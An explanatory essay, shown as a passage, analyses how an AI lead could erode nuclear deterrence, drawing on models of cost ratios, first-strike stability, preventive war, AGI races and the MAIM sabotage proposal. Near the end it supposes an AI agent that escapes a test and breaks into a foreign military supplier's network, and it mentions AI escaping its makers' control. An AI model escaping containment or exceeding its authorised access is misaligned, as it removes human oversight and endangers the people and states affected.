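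| Nuclear weapons stationed in orbit | Perhaps a few years | Loss of control, very short warning |

Decoys are the cheapest way to counter interceptors that strike warheads in space, and they add no nuclear weapons that could be involved in an accident. However, missiles release decoys only after their engines stop, so decoys do not work against interceptors that strike during the boost phase. A state needs more missiles or faster-burning ones to counter those.

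Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, avoids missile defences completely. Fearon links it to Russian worries after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Russian television showed a design in 2015, and Vladimir Putin announced a successful test of its reactor in October 2025. Even at 100 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would take more than three days to travel 8,000 kilometres, so it is poorly suited to a surprise attack on silos but fairly well suited to retaliation. That should make it less alarming than a new missile. But a government might struggle to recall the torpedo after days in deep water, and would have to trust its software to work as intended.

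In 1969 the Soviet Union deployed missiles that could send a warhead part of the way round the Earth and approach from an unexpected direction. Stein and colleagues note Putin's suggestion that the new Sarmat missile could fly over the South Pole. A weapon that stays in orbit is much worse for stability. It would break the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, its owner could not easily repair or retrieve it, and it could strike with little warning, so a rival would have good reason to see it as preparation for a first strike. Stein and colleagues also discuss American intelligence about a Russian programme to put a nuclear weapon in orbit to disable satellites. They consider weapons of this kind dangerous to stability, but more missiles and faster engines fairly harmless.

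Fearon thinks smugglers could bring small nuclear devices into a rival's country, as they already do with large volumes of drugs, and he doubts that AI could guarantee finding them all. This may be the quickest way for a state with spare warheads to preserve its ability to retaliate, but it is also the most dangerous. The owner could not guard the devices properly, a small group might take control of one, and the rival could not tell whether they were meant for retaliation or a surprise attack. If the rival found one during a crisis, it might conclude that war had begun.

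Pimpale estimates that a power with a sufficient lead in AI could be ready to disarm its rival within two to five years, and that the rival would adapt more slowly. Russia took about ten years to get from showing Poseidon's design to announcing the reactor test, though AI might also speed up such work for the lagging state. If it did not, a government with only two years would not have the safer weapons, such as faster-burning missiles, ready in time. It could still add decoys and load more warheads. If it thought those were not enough, it might turn to hidden devices or give more officers the power to launch.

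## How large an AI lead would be needed to disarm a rival

A nuclear power can usually counter a single new weapon. It can add decoys to its missiles if a rival builds interceptors, and put its launchers on road vehicles if the rival's missiles become more accurate. But a rival with a large lead in AI might improve its sensors, missiles and interceptors together, and then defeat each countermeasure for less than it cost to produce, in which case the AI lead would matter more than any one weapon.

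### When interceptors cost less than missiles

Pimpale (2026) makes this case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, using the cost-exchange ratio described earlier. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the defender must spend ten dollars to counter each dollar the attacker spends on missiles, so missile defence is a losing strategy. If automated research and production cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's price stayed the same, the defender would spend only ten cents per attacker's dollar, and a lagging state that built more missiles would only exhaust its own resources.

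Pimpale adds that past arms races ended when both sides found them too expensive and agreed on limits. If AI keeps cutting one side's costs, that side has less reason each year to stop. In his mid-2030s scenario, AI does most of the programming and design while people run the experiments and build the hardware. He does not assume superintelligence or better robots.

His evidence comes partly from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

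| Type of spending | Share of the total | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Most of the engineering and analysis, but not supply the fuel, test sites and hardware |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Nearly all of it |
| Making and launching rockets | 31–51% | Some of the engineering, but not the welding, assembly and materials |

If AI did everything in the first two rows at no cost and changed nothing in the third, rockets would cost 31 to 51 percent of what they do now, making them two to three times cheaper. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to remove 68 to 80 percent of the cost of making and launching them. Pimpale predicts a tenfold fall for military hardware in general, but that would only bring the interceptor in his example down to $1 million, the price of the missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold fall.

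AI could reduce the third row more than this suggests, because the row includes parts from suppliers who employ their own engineers and lawyers. Pimpale's example is the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. One can cost over $100,000, though its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest covers design and testing, and makers have to recover those costs from a small number of sales.

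But if a state built 100,000 interceptors, the design cost per interceptor would be small even without AI. A $1 billion design adds $10 million to the price of each interceptor if a state builds 100, and $10,000 if it builds 100,000. At that scale the price depends mostly on materials, machines and factory work, and the accounts of companies that build rockets in small numbers are a poor guide to those costs.

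In his longer article, Pimpale estimates that AI could cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million. Each interceptor now sits in its own silo, which costs about $21 million, and he expects AI to reduce that cost only a little. The total would therefore fall from $91 million to $24 million, slightly less than fourfold, unless several interceptors share a launch site.

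He puts the cost of 100,000 interceptors in orbit at about $20 billion, far below the $9 trillion implied by the Congressional Budget Office's prices. Half of his figure is for launches, assuming reusable rockets cut the price from about $1,600 per kilogram to $100. At today's price, the launches alone would cost $160 billion. The other half assumes that each interceptor costs $100,000. That guess starts from a 1988 government estimate for a system that nobody built, equivalent to roughly $1 million per interceptor in today's money.

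Even if he is right, cheap interceptors in orbit would not by themselves reverse the cost ratio. By the American Physical Society's figures, a defender needs about 1,600 more interceptors for each extra solid-fuel missile that the other side can launch at the same moment from the same area. At $200,000 per interceptor, the defender would spend $320 million to counter a $1 million missile.

The cost ratio reverses only if a first strike has already destroyed nearly all of the laggard's missiles. If one missile in 100 survives, the laggard must spend $100 million on 100 missiles to have one more to fire. If one in 1,000 survives, it must spend $1 billion, and the leader's interceptors cost less. These figures leave out the laggard's silos and the leader's extra warheads. So the leader's advantage in production depends on first finding and hitting the rival's weapons, which is subject to the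 physical limits on detection described earlier.

### A lead of one to three years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but it lost the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in areas such as guided weapons, sensors and stealth aircraft.

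His argument turns a short lead in AI into a long lead in weapons:

technological gap = lead in AI × how much AI speeds up military research

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a speed-up of at least ten times. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, but a one-year lead would be worth only about ten. Pimpale puts the present American lead over China at about seven months. AI would have to speed up research about 34 times to turn that lead into a 20-year gap. Aschenbrenner thinks, however, that a lead of months could be enough if AI improves itself very quickly.

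He also thinks the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces. Better sensors would find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage its weapons on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles.

The Gulf War is weak evidence for this part of the claim. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition still struggled to find its mobile missiles. To disarm Russia or China, an attacker would have to find almost all of theirs. Aschenbrenner also cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 missiles. If all of them had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through could have destroyed three cities.

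A common reply to Aschenbrenner is that new weapons take time to build and put into service. He concedes that "many frictions" could slow things down, but still expects older militaries to be hopelessly outclassed within years. Pimpale estimates that building a missile defence good enough to stop a weakened retaliation would take three to five years, which fits poorly with the lower end of his two-to-five-year estimate for preparing a disarming strike. He expects production lines and rocket launches to limit how fast this can be done, since much of the know-how that makes a factory work is unwritten. If each interceptor weighs a tonne, putting 100,000 into orbit would take 1,000 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes, or about five a week for four years.

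Slow construction does not by itself cancel a lead. If both sides need four years to build the same system, the side that starts two years earlier still finishes two years earlier. Slow construction helps the laggard when its countermeasures are quicker to build than the leader's weapons, and when it can see those weapons coming. Nobody could hide a large missile shield, so Pimpale thinks it would better suit a leader that builds openly and hopes its rival gives in without a fight, though the rival would then have time to work on countermeasures.

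### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned this kind of race into a model. They wanted to know when the first very capable AI system would disable all others and when several would survive. The model has four durations:

- Takeoff time runs from the moment a system exists until it is acting freely and can prepare an attack or a defence.
- Lag is how much later the second system begins its takeoff.
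- Attack time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

The clock starts when the leader's takeoff begins. Its attack comes after the takeoff time plus the attack time. The second system starts later, so its defence is ready only after the lag, its own takeoff time and the defence time. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

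takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving

attack time < lag + defence time

The model fits cyberattacks best. In the earlier example, a flaw takes 20 days to exploit and 14 to repair. If the defender gets an equally good AI four months after the attacker, the attacker has about 114 days to strike. The four-month lag delays the defender far more than the two-week repair.

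Nobody knows the true durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a bell curve with an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far the true value is likely to be from the average. The table gives their two cases and adds a third with the same averages as the second but more uncertainty. The unit can be days or months.

| | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the leader prevails |
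|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | about 1 |
| Slow attack | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.003 |
| Slow attack, more uncertainty | 15 ± 10 | 30 ± 10 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.2 |

In the second case the attack takes an average of 30 units and the defence is ready after 18, so the attack nearly always comes too late. The leader's chance of winning is this small only if the durations are known to within a few units. With the wider uncertainty that seems more realistic for an untried technology, the leader wins about one time in five.

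Under the formula, the leader wins if its lead over the rival exceeds the attack time minus the defence time. The next table applies this to Pimpale's two to five years, with different times for the rival to build a countermeasure.

| | Countermeasure takes 1 year | Countermeasure takes 3 years | Countermeasure takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack takes 2 years** | lead of over 1 year | any lead | any lead |
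| **Attack takes 5 years** | lead of over 4 years | lead of over 2 years | any lead |

A seven-month lead is enough only where the countermeasure takes longer than the attack. Aschenbrenner's three-year lead would be enough in every case except the one at the bottom left. The lead needed therefore depends heavily on which countermeasures would still work. Loading more warheads onto existing missiles could take a year or less for some weapons, while Russia has needed about ten years for its nuclear-powered torpedo.

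The table assumes that the laggard starts its defence only when its own AI has caught up. But a state that sees thousands of interceptors going into orbit can start loading warheads at once, with ordinary engineers. The main delay is then the time it takes to notice and decide. That could still be long, because governments often misjudge their rivals' progress. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* gives as examples the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and the recent surprise at how cheaply Chinese companies such as DeepSeek had built capable AI.

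### What the model leaves out

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, takeoff time does not affect the lead needed to disarm a rival, because both systems take off in the same time and a finished defence stops any attack, however capable the attacker has become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that the shape of takeoff matters. In his example, a project needs nine months to reach a point where progress speeds up, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead is therefore strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the faster stage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of takeoff has no effect in their model, but concede that it would if the chance of winning depended on relative ability. It probably does for missile defence, since a shield that stops current missiles may fail against newer ones.

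The basic model also leaves out retaliation. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as an action that permanently disables an opponent that has no defence ready, so the victim never retaliates. But a nuclear-armed power that is behind in AI can retaliate with the weapons it already has.

A later version partly repairs this by letting the systems weigh gains and losses. If p is the chance of winning, the leader attacks when

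p × value of victory + (1 − p) × value of failure > value of holding back

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Nuclear retaliation is such a penalty, and with the stakes in the first section's peacetime example, a leader must again be more than 99 percent sure of success before attacking. In one of their illustrations, an attacker that is 92 percent sure would attack only if the harm from failure were less than about 11.5 times the value of victory. But this version still assumes that a leader either wins or is punished, when a leader could disable most of a rival's forces and still lose several cities to the rest.

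The model also assumes that the two sides cannot bargain, because the leader could accept concessions and attack anyway. The paper acknowledges that thinking about cybersecurity shaped the model, which does not naturally describe a conflict closer to conventional war. The model is useful for showing which durations matter, but its probabilities are of little use for predicting a contest between nuclear states.

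### Buying time

If these arguments are right, nuclear weapons may protect a state that is behind in AI only temporarily. The leader is unlikely to strike until it is almost certain of success, and reaching that point takes years. A lagging state with capable AI of its own can use those years to build quieter submarines and faster-burning missiles, and perhaps to catch up in AI, but a state without it may be unable to stop its position from getting worse.

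Suppose the chance of devastating retaliation starts at 50 percent and the leader's progress halves it every year. After six years, the chance falls below the 0.8 percent limit from the first section's peacetime example. If the laggard recovers half of each year's loss, reaching that limit takes 15 years.

Russia may be in the weaker position. Pimpale treats it only as a possible target because it has no significant AI industry, and he expects its military to rely on open models several years behind the best. The gap may be smaller, since open models are estimated to trail by only four to six months in cyber tasks. But Russia would still need the chips to run such models at scale and the factories to build what they design.

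The argument is weaker as a prediction that the laggard must eventually lose. That prediction depends on the leader's progress never reaching a physical limit and on old countermeasures ceasing to work, although decoys and hidden weapons need little AI. It also depends on the laggard waiting, but a government that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act early.

A laggard could instead use the time to negotiate. Pimpale expects the leader to bargain based on the strength it will have later, so its terms would look harsh relative to the present gap. The leader might demand minerals, open markets or the laggard's claims in space. He thinks the laggard should probably accept, since the offer would be worse in a few years.

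To stop the leader from breaking its promise, he suggests that it put up collateral, such as its last generation of missile designs or AI models, which the laggard would receive after a violation. If this worked, it would answer Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's objection to bargaining. But someone would have to hold the collateral securely, and a power strong enough to disarm its rival might be strong enough to take the collateral back.

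### Pressure below the nuclear threshold

The leader may not need to disarm its rival. Even if nuclear deterrence prevents complete domination, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued on 80,000 Hours, it still allows much partial domination. A leader could build overwhelming conventional forces and then make one demand at a time, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. It could press for Taiwan's formal independence, for example, once China had no hope of winning a war over the island. Between demands, it could slow the rival's economy with hard-to-trace cyberattacks and use propaganda to persuade the rival's officials that resistance was pointless. If the rival had capable AI advisers of its own, they might expose some of the propaganda.

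This strategy is risky because nobody knows which demand would start a war. If each demand carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear war, the total risk after 20 demands would be about 33 percent. Keeping the total below 0.8 percent would require keeping the risk of each below about 0.04 percent. AI might help the leading power predict its rival's reactions, but those can depend on pride, domestic politics or a politician's fear of losing office, and the rival's leaders may not know in advance when they would stop conceding.

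The laggard can try to use this uncertainty by announcing a limit early, while its threat to defend that limit is still believable. Otherwise it may give up its allies, its markets and its influence over its neighbours even though its nuclear arsenal is intact. A leader could force these concessions with a much smaller lead than it would need to find all of the laggard's submarines.

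## How fear of being disarmed can lead a state to attack first

A state that expects a rival to disarm it may attack before the rival is ready. The attack is pre-emptive if the state believes the rival is about to strike, and preventive if it expects no strike soon but thinks it will be weaker later. AI could strengthen both motives, even when the rival does not intend to attack.

### Reciprocal fear

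The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both might prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot for fear that the other will, and each knows that the other has the same fear. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether such fear could lead two rational governments to attack, with a small initial chance of attack growing through a "multiplier" effect. He developed the idea in a 1960 book.

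The calculation for each government is simple. Let C₁ be the cost it expects if it strikes first, C₂ the cost if the enemy strikes first, and q the chance that the enemy will strike. Waiting has an expected cost of qC₂, so striking first is better when

q > C₁ ÷ C₂

Suppose a state would lose 60 units by striking first, because the enemy would still retaliate with much of its force, and 100 if the enemy struck first. The state should then strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 60 percent likely. If AI could find and destroy most of the enemy's weapons, reducing the loss from striking first to 10, that threshold would fall to 10 percent. This rule leaves out any gains from victory and any losses from waiting when no attack comes.

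The multiplier arises because the enemy can make the same calculation. Suppose each government sees a 5 percent chance that the other will attack whatever happens. Otherwise, it thinks the other's threshold is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 2. A government whose threshold is above 1 would never strike out of fear alone. There is then a 2.5 percent chance that fearing a 5 percent risk of attack would be enough to make the other side strike, which raises the total risk to about 7.4 percent. That larger risk would exceed a few more of the possible thresholds, and so on, until the total settles at about 9.5 percent.

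If new technology lowers the top of the range from 2 to 1.25, the risk settles at about 21 percent. If the top falls to 1, the risk keeps rising until each government is certain that the other will attack. But if both governments know that neither has a threshold below, for example, 0.2, the original 5 percent risk is too low to make either attack out of fear, so it doesn't grow. A secure second strike protects peace in this way because it keeps C₁ close to C₂ on both sides.

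### Measuring first-strike stability

Glenn Kent and David Thaler turned the comparison of costs into an index in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). The index multiplies the two sides' ratios:

(C₁ ÷ C₂ for one side) × (C₁ ÷ C₂ for the other)

An index near 1 means that neither side would gain much by attacking first, and an index near 0 means that at least one side would gain a great deal. If both sides have a ratio of 0.6, the index is the product of the two, 0.36. If AI cuts one side's ratio to 0.1, the index falls to 0.06.

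The index is less useful for judging an AI lead because it does not show which side is nervous. Two equal powers with ratios of about 0.25 would score 0.06, the same as the unequal pair. In the unequal pair, only the leader has a strong reason to strike on slight suspicion. But the laggard knows this, so it has more reason to expect an attack, and the leader has to allow for that fear.

In the RAND study *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found that cutting the number of American and Soviet weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more. Schelling had argued earlier, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, that a limit on missiles that looks sensible as disarmament may look wrong to someone worried about surprise attack. If a country needs ten of its missiles to survive an attack, and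 an attacker can destroy 90 percent of them, a limit of 100 missiles leaves ten on average and a limit of 20 leaves two.

In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990), Kent and Thaler judged the US-Soviet nuclear balance robust, but thought that a nationwide missile defence on either side would generally weaken it. An imperfect defence works best against a retaliation already weakened by a first strike, so it reduces a state's losses from striking first (C₁) more than its losses from striking second (C₂).

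Leaders may not follow the rule. Paul Davis, another RAND researcher, argued that they might strike out of desperation or fatalism. So his *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989) tried to represent how people decide under such pressure. A balance that looks stable on the index could fail if a leader came to believe war was inevitable, which in the formula means q is close to 1.

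### Launch on warning

A government that fears losing the missiles in its silos can launch them when its sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's warheads arrive. Strategists call this launch on warning. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes much less, so leaders would have only minutes to decide.

A policy of launching missiles on warning of an attack makes a disarming strike harder, because the attacker's warheads may hit empty silos. It also lets a nervous government wait for evidence of an attack instead of firing on suspicion. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, and there were several serious false alarms during the Cold War.

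How much a government should trust a warning of attack depends on how likely an attack was before the warning. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the sensors detect 99 percent of real attacks.

| | Chance of an attack that day | Chance of a false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
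| Crisis with more false alarms | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% |

The third row is the worrying one because in a crisis both sides move forces and test each other's defences, so sensors are more likely to raise false alarms. A government with a threshold of 0.6 would not launch at 50 percent, but one with a threshold of 0.1 would, and even the peacetime alarm would bring it close to launching.

AI might reduce false alarms by comparing many sensors quickly, but an intruder might also use it to blind those sensors or feed them false signs of an attack. The safest remedy is to have enough missile submarines at sea that losing the silos would not matter much, since leaders could then wait to confirm an attack before responding. China still has few missile submarines, so once its early-warning system is ready, it may depend on alarms more than the United States has to.

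### Attacking before the balance shifts

War destroys wealth and lives, so there should always be some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute that leaves both sides better off than fighting. States sometimes fail to agree on one because they lack information about each other's strength or resolve. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, concentrated on another reason, which is that no authority can make a state keep its promises.

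Suppose a strong state faces a rival whose power is growing. The rival can offer a generous deal to avoid war now, but the declining state foresees that the rival will want to renegotiate once it is stronger. If the shift in power is large and quick enough, the declining state does better to fight before it happens, even though both states would prefer an enforceable deal.

A simplified version of Powell's condition shows what "large and quick enough" means. Let p be the declining state's chance of winning now, and p′ its chance after the shift. Fighting destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, and w is the weight that leaders give today to what happens after the shift. War follows when

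p(1 − d) + w(1 − p′)(1 − d) > 1

No deal can satisfy both states if the share the declining state can expect to seize now and the share the rising state will be able to seize later add up to more than everything at stake. This is true even of a deal that gives the declining state everything in the meantime.

Suppose a state's chance of winning a war will fall from 70 percent to 20 percent, and its leaders value each year 5 percent less than the one before.

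| When the shift comes | Share that fighting destroys | Declining state's claim | Rising state's claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 20% | 0.56 | 0.61 | 1.17, so war |
| In 8 years | 20% | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.98, so a deal is possible |
| In 1 year | 50% | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.73, so a deal is possible |

Preventive war is less likely when power shifts slowly, because the rising state has more time to make concessions to keep the peace. It is even less likely when war would be more destructive, which is why nuclear weapons usually make preventive war not worth fighting.

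AI could undo this protection if the rising state expects to be able to disarm its rival. It could take everything later and lose almost nothing itself, so its claim in the second term would be about 0.95. Suppose that fighting now would destroy 90 percent of what is at stake. The declining state's claim is then only 0.07, but the two claims add up to 1.02, so war is slightly better for it than submission. This treats domination by the rival as a complete loss. Many people would choose domination over a nuclear war, so the result is a better guide to what frightened leaders might do than to what would be good for their country.

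Powell showed that the same mechanism explains pre-emptive attack. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's account of his argument, a state facing a first-strike advantage must use it or let it pass to the opponent, which amounts to a large and sudden shift in power. They object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the problem unless the war wipes out one side, which very few wars do. This objection is weaker here, because a successful disarming strike would end the rival's ability to threaten the attacker, at least for a while. It is stronger for a limited attack on a rival's laboratories or chip factories, which the rival could rebuild.

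A second mechanism in Powell's article requires no shift in power. Peace can be expensive if each side has to keep buying the forces that deter the other. If deterrence takes 5 percent of national income every year, and leaders discount the future at 5 percent a year, the total burden equals one year's income to them. War would look cheaper if they expected it to cost less than that and to remove the threat for good. An endless race in AI-built weapons could produce such a burden, though nuclear retaliation would normally make war far more expensive.

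### When waiting is as dangerous as acting

The economist David Tan applies similar reasoning to the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares that race with a nuclear standoff, which is the simpler case. Let I be the cost of attacking, D the cost of catastrophe, and π the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. If waiting is safe, a strike makes sense only when the prize is greater than

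(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more a state must stand to gain before striking first is worthwhile. The required gain falls as a disarming strike becomes more reliable.

Tan's model of the AI race assumes that the first state to deploy AGI dominates the other completely. The AGI does what its makers want with probability π, and if it does not, everyone suffers harm D. The state that waits gets nothing if its rival's AGI works and suffers the same catastrophe if it fails. A state therefore faces the same expected loss, (1 − π)D, whether it leads or follows, so this loss doesn't affect its choice. However terrible the catastrophe would be, a state prefers to go first whenever the prize is greater than I ÷ π, where I is the added cost of going first.

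The table shows the prize needed in each case when I is 1 and D is 1,000.

| Chance of success, π | Nuclear first strike | Deploying AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,002 | 2 |
| 90% | 112 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 11 | 1.01 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.001 |

Tan calls the range between the two figures the "suicide region". With a 90 percent chance of success and a prize worth 50, a state that deploys can expect to lose 56. It deploys anyway, because it expects to lose 100 if its rival goes first.

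The contrast with nuclear weapons depends on the assumption that waiting is safe in the nuclear case, which, as the first section's example showed, it is not in a crisis. If a government that waits faces a chance q of suffering the same loss D, the prize it needs falls to

(I + (1 − π − q)D) ÷ π

As in the AI race, D drops out when q equals 1 − π, the chance that the government's own strike would fail. This is Schelling's problem again. If the strike is 90 percent reliable, believing there is a 10 percent chance of being attacked is enough to remove the restraint that D provides.

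Tan's assumption of complete domination is doubtful. A follower whose submarines survived could still defend its vital interests, so it would keep part of the prize. Within the model, though, this matters less than one might expect. If the follower keeps a share S, the leader needs a prize of I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π). At a 90 percent chance of success (π = 0.9), a share of 30 percent raises that threshold only from 1.1 to 2.8 times I. Tan proposes treaties that share the winnings, but by his formula the follower's share would have to be almost half to remove the suicide region in this example.

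The assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if one waits matters more. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability a, and that nothing bad happens if neither side deploys. The prize needed is then (I + (1 − a)(1 − π)D) ÷ π. At a 90 percent chance of success, the prize must be 12 if the rival is 90 percent likely to deploy and 57 if it is 50 percent likely. The size of the catastrophe starts to restrain both sides as soon as each thinks the other might hold back.

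Tan replies that his model describes a race already under way. He contrasts it with a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which states choose whether to race at all and can sustain mutual restraint if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. The models differ mainly in whether they assume governments have already passed the point where they could stop.

A government that trusts its own caution more than its rival's has a stronger reason to deploy first. Suppose it believes that its AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 percent. In Tan's model, getting there first is then worth an extra 100 to it, which is the expected loss from catastrophe that it thinks it would prevent. It would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. A penalty that falls only on the leader has the opposite effect, because a government can avoid it by not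 going first. Tan suggests a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, and a rival's threat of sabotage might work in a similar way.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the AGI race poses a dilemma. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, so winning is worth less than supporters of the race think. If AGI breaks deterrence, the world becomes extremely dangerous whoever wins, because threatened states will take desperate steps to keep their ability to retaliate.

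A state that fears being disarmed could delegate launch authority in advance to more people, or build a "dead hand" that fires unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. A dead hand would be dangerous even with reliable equipment. If the state had to send a cancellation every day and each had a one in 100,000 chance of failing, the risk of an accidental launch over ten years would be about 3.6 percent. Goldstein and Salib also imagine a weak state threatening to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, in the hope that the smoke would wreck the climate for everyone. Missile defence could not stop that, but the threat would be hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal.

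The dilemma leaves out the case in which AGI does not break deterrence but governments fear that it will. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Such worries would be hard to dispel because nobody can count AI capabilities as inspectors count missiles, and a state might not know that an intruder had already compromised its systems. Two governments could therefore each enter a confrontation believing they were likely to win.

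Rendall and colleagues doubt that preventive war is likely at present. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's AI programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power is hard to imagine. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and it or China might take a similar risk to avoid being dominated. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

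They conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race, which China does not yet seem determined to run. Sarah Kreps takes a different view in her chapter for Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow's deep uncertainty about each other contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten this period, provided states could see one another's test results and computing power. AGI itself might then help by forecasting how a rival would interpret a threat or a blockade.

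Kreps is right that ignorance can cause war, and openness has calmed rivals before. In 1961 American satellite pictures showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, which ended fears that it was far ahead. This supports openness but does not justify acceleration. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to increase secrecy, and Kreps accepts that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain period will be short even without acceleration.

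Powell's work implies that better information does not prevent every war. Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Similarly, a state that saw clearly into a rival's laboratories, and learned that the rival would be able to disarm everyone else within a year, could launch an attack that uncertainty had delayed. Tan expects inspections to calm both sides while AGI is far off, but says they could set off a sprint once one side is close. The total in Powell's condition also rises as the shift in power comes sooner, so a faster race gives the state that is behind more reason to attack. Openness combined with a slower pace looks safer than either a secret race or an open sprint.

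### A channel for AI incidents

Rivals can also reduce q, the fear of imminent attack, by talking. In an essay reprinted in 2005, Schelling urged "military collaboration with potential enemies" to make war less likely, and he saw this as a much wider field than disarmament. The United States and China took a small step of this kind in September 2026. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reported that Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments were due to talk again by November.

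The channel could help most with accidents. Suppose that an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into the network of a Chinese military supplier. Chinese officials might see a 20 percent chance that the intrusion was the start of an attack. If a prompt explanation and technical evidence lowered their estimate to 5 percent, a government with a threshold of 10 percent would no longer have a reason to strike. The evidence matters more than the explanation, because a state preparing an attack would also say that the intrusion was an accident. Washington could make its account more credible by shutting down the agent in a way that Chinese officials could verify and by giving them its activity logs.

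## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects

A state that fears what a rival's AI will make possible could attack the AI project itself rather than the rival's missiles, perhaps early enough that a power cut or a corrupted file would be enough to stop it. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the data company Scale AI, proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, each great power would expect its rivals to sabotage any bid to dominate them through superintelligence, so none would make the bid.

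### The proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's bid for superintelligence endangers other states because it could dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, while an AI that escaped its control would threaten everyone, including its allies. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without people and engineers its own successors. AI that only helps human researchers would not count.

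The response would escalate in steps, starting with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Next would come open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the rival several chances to back down.

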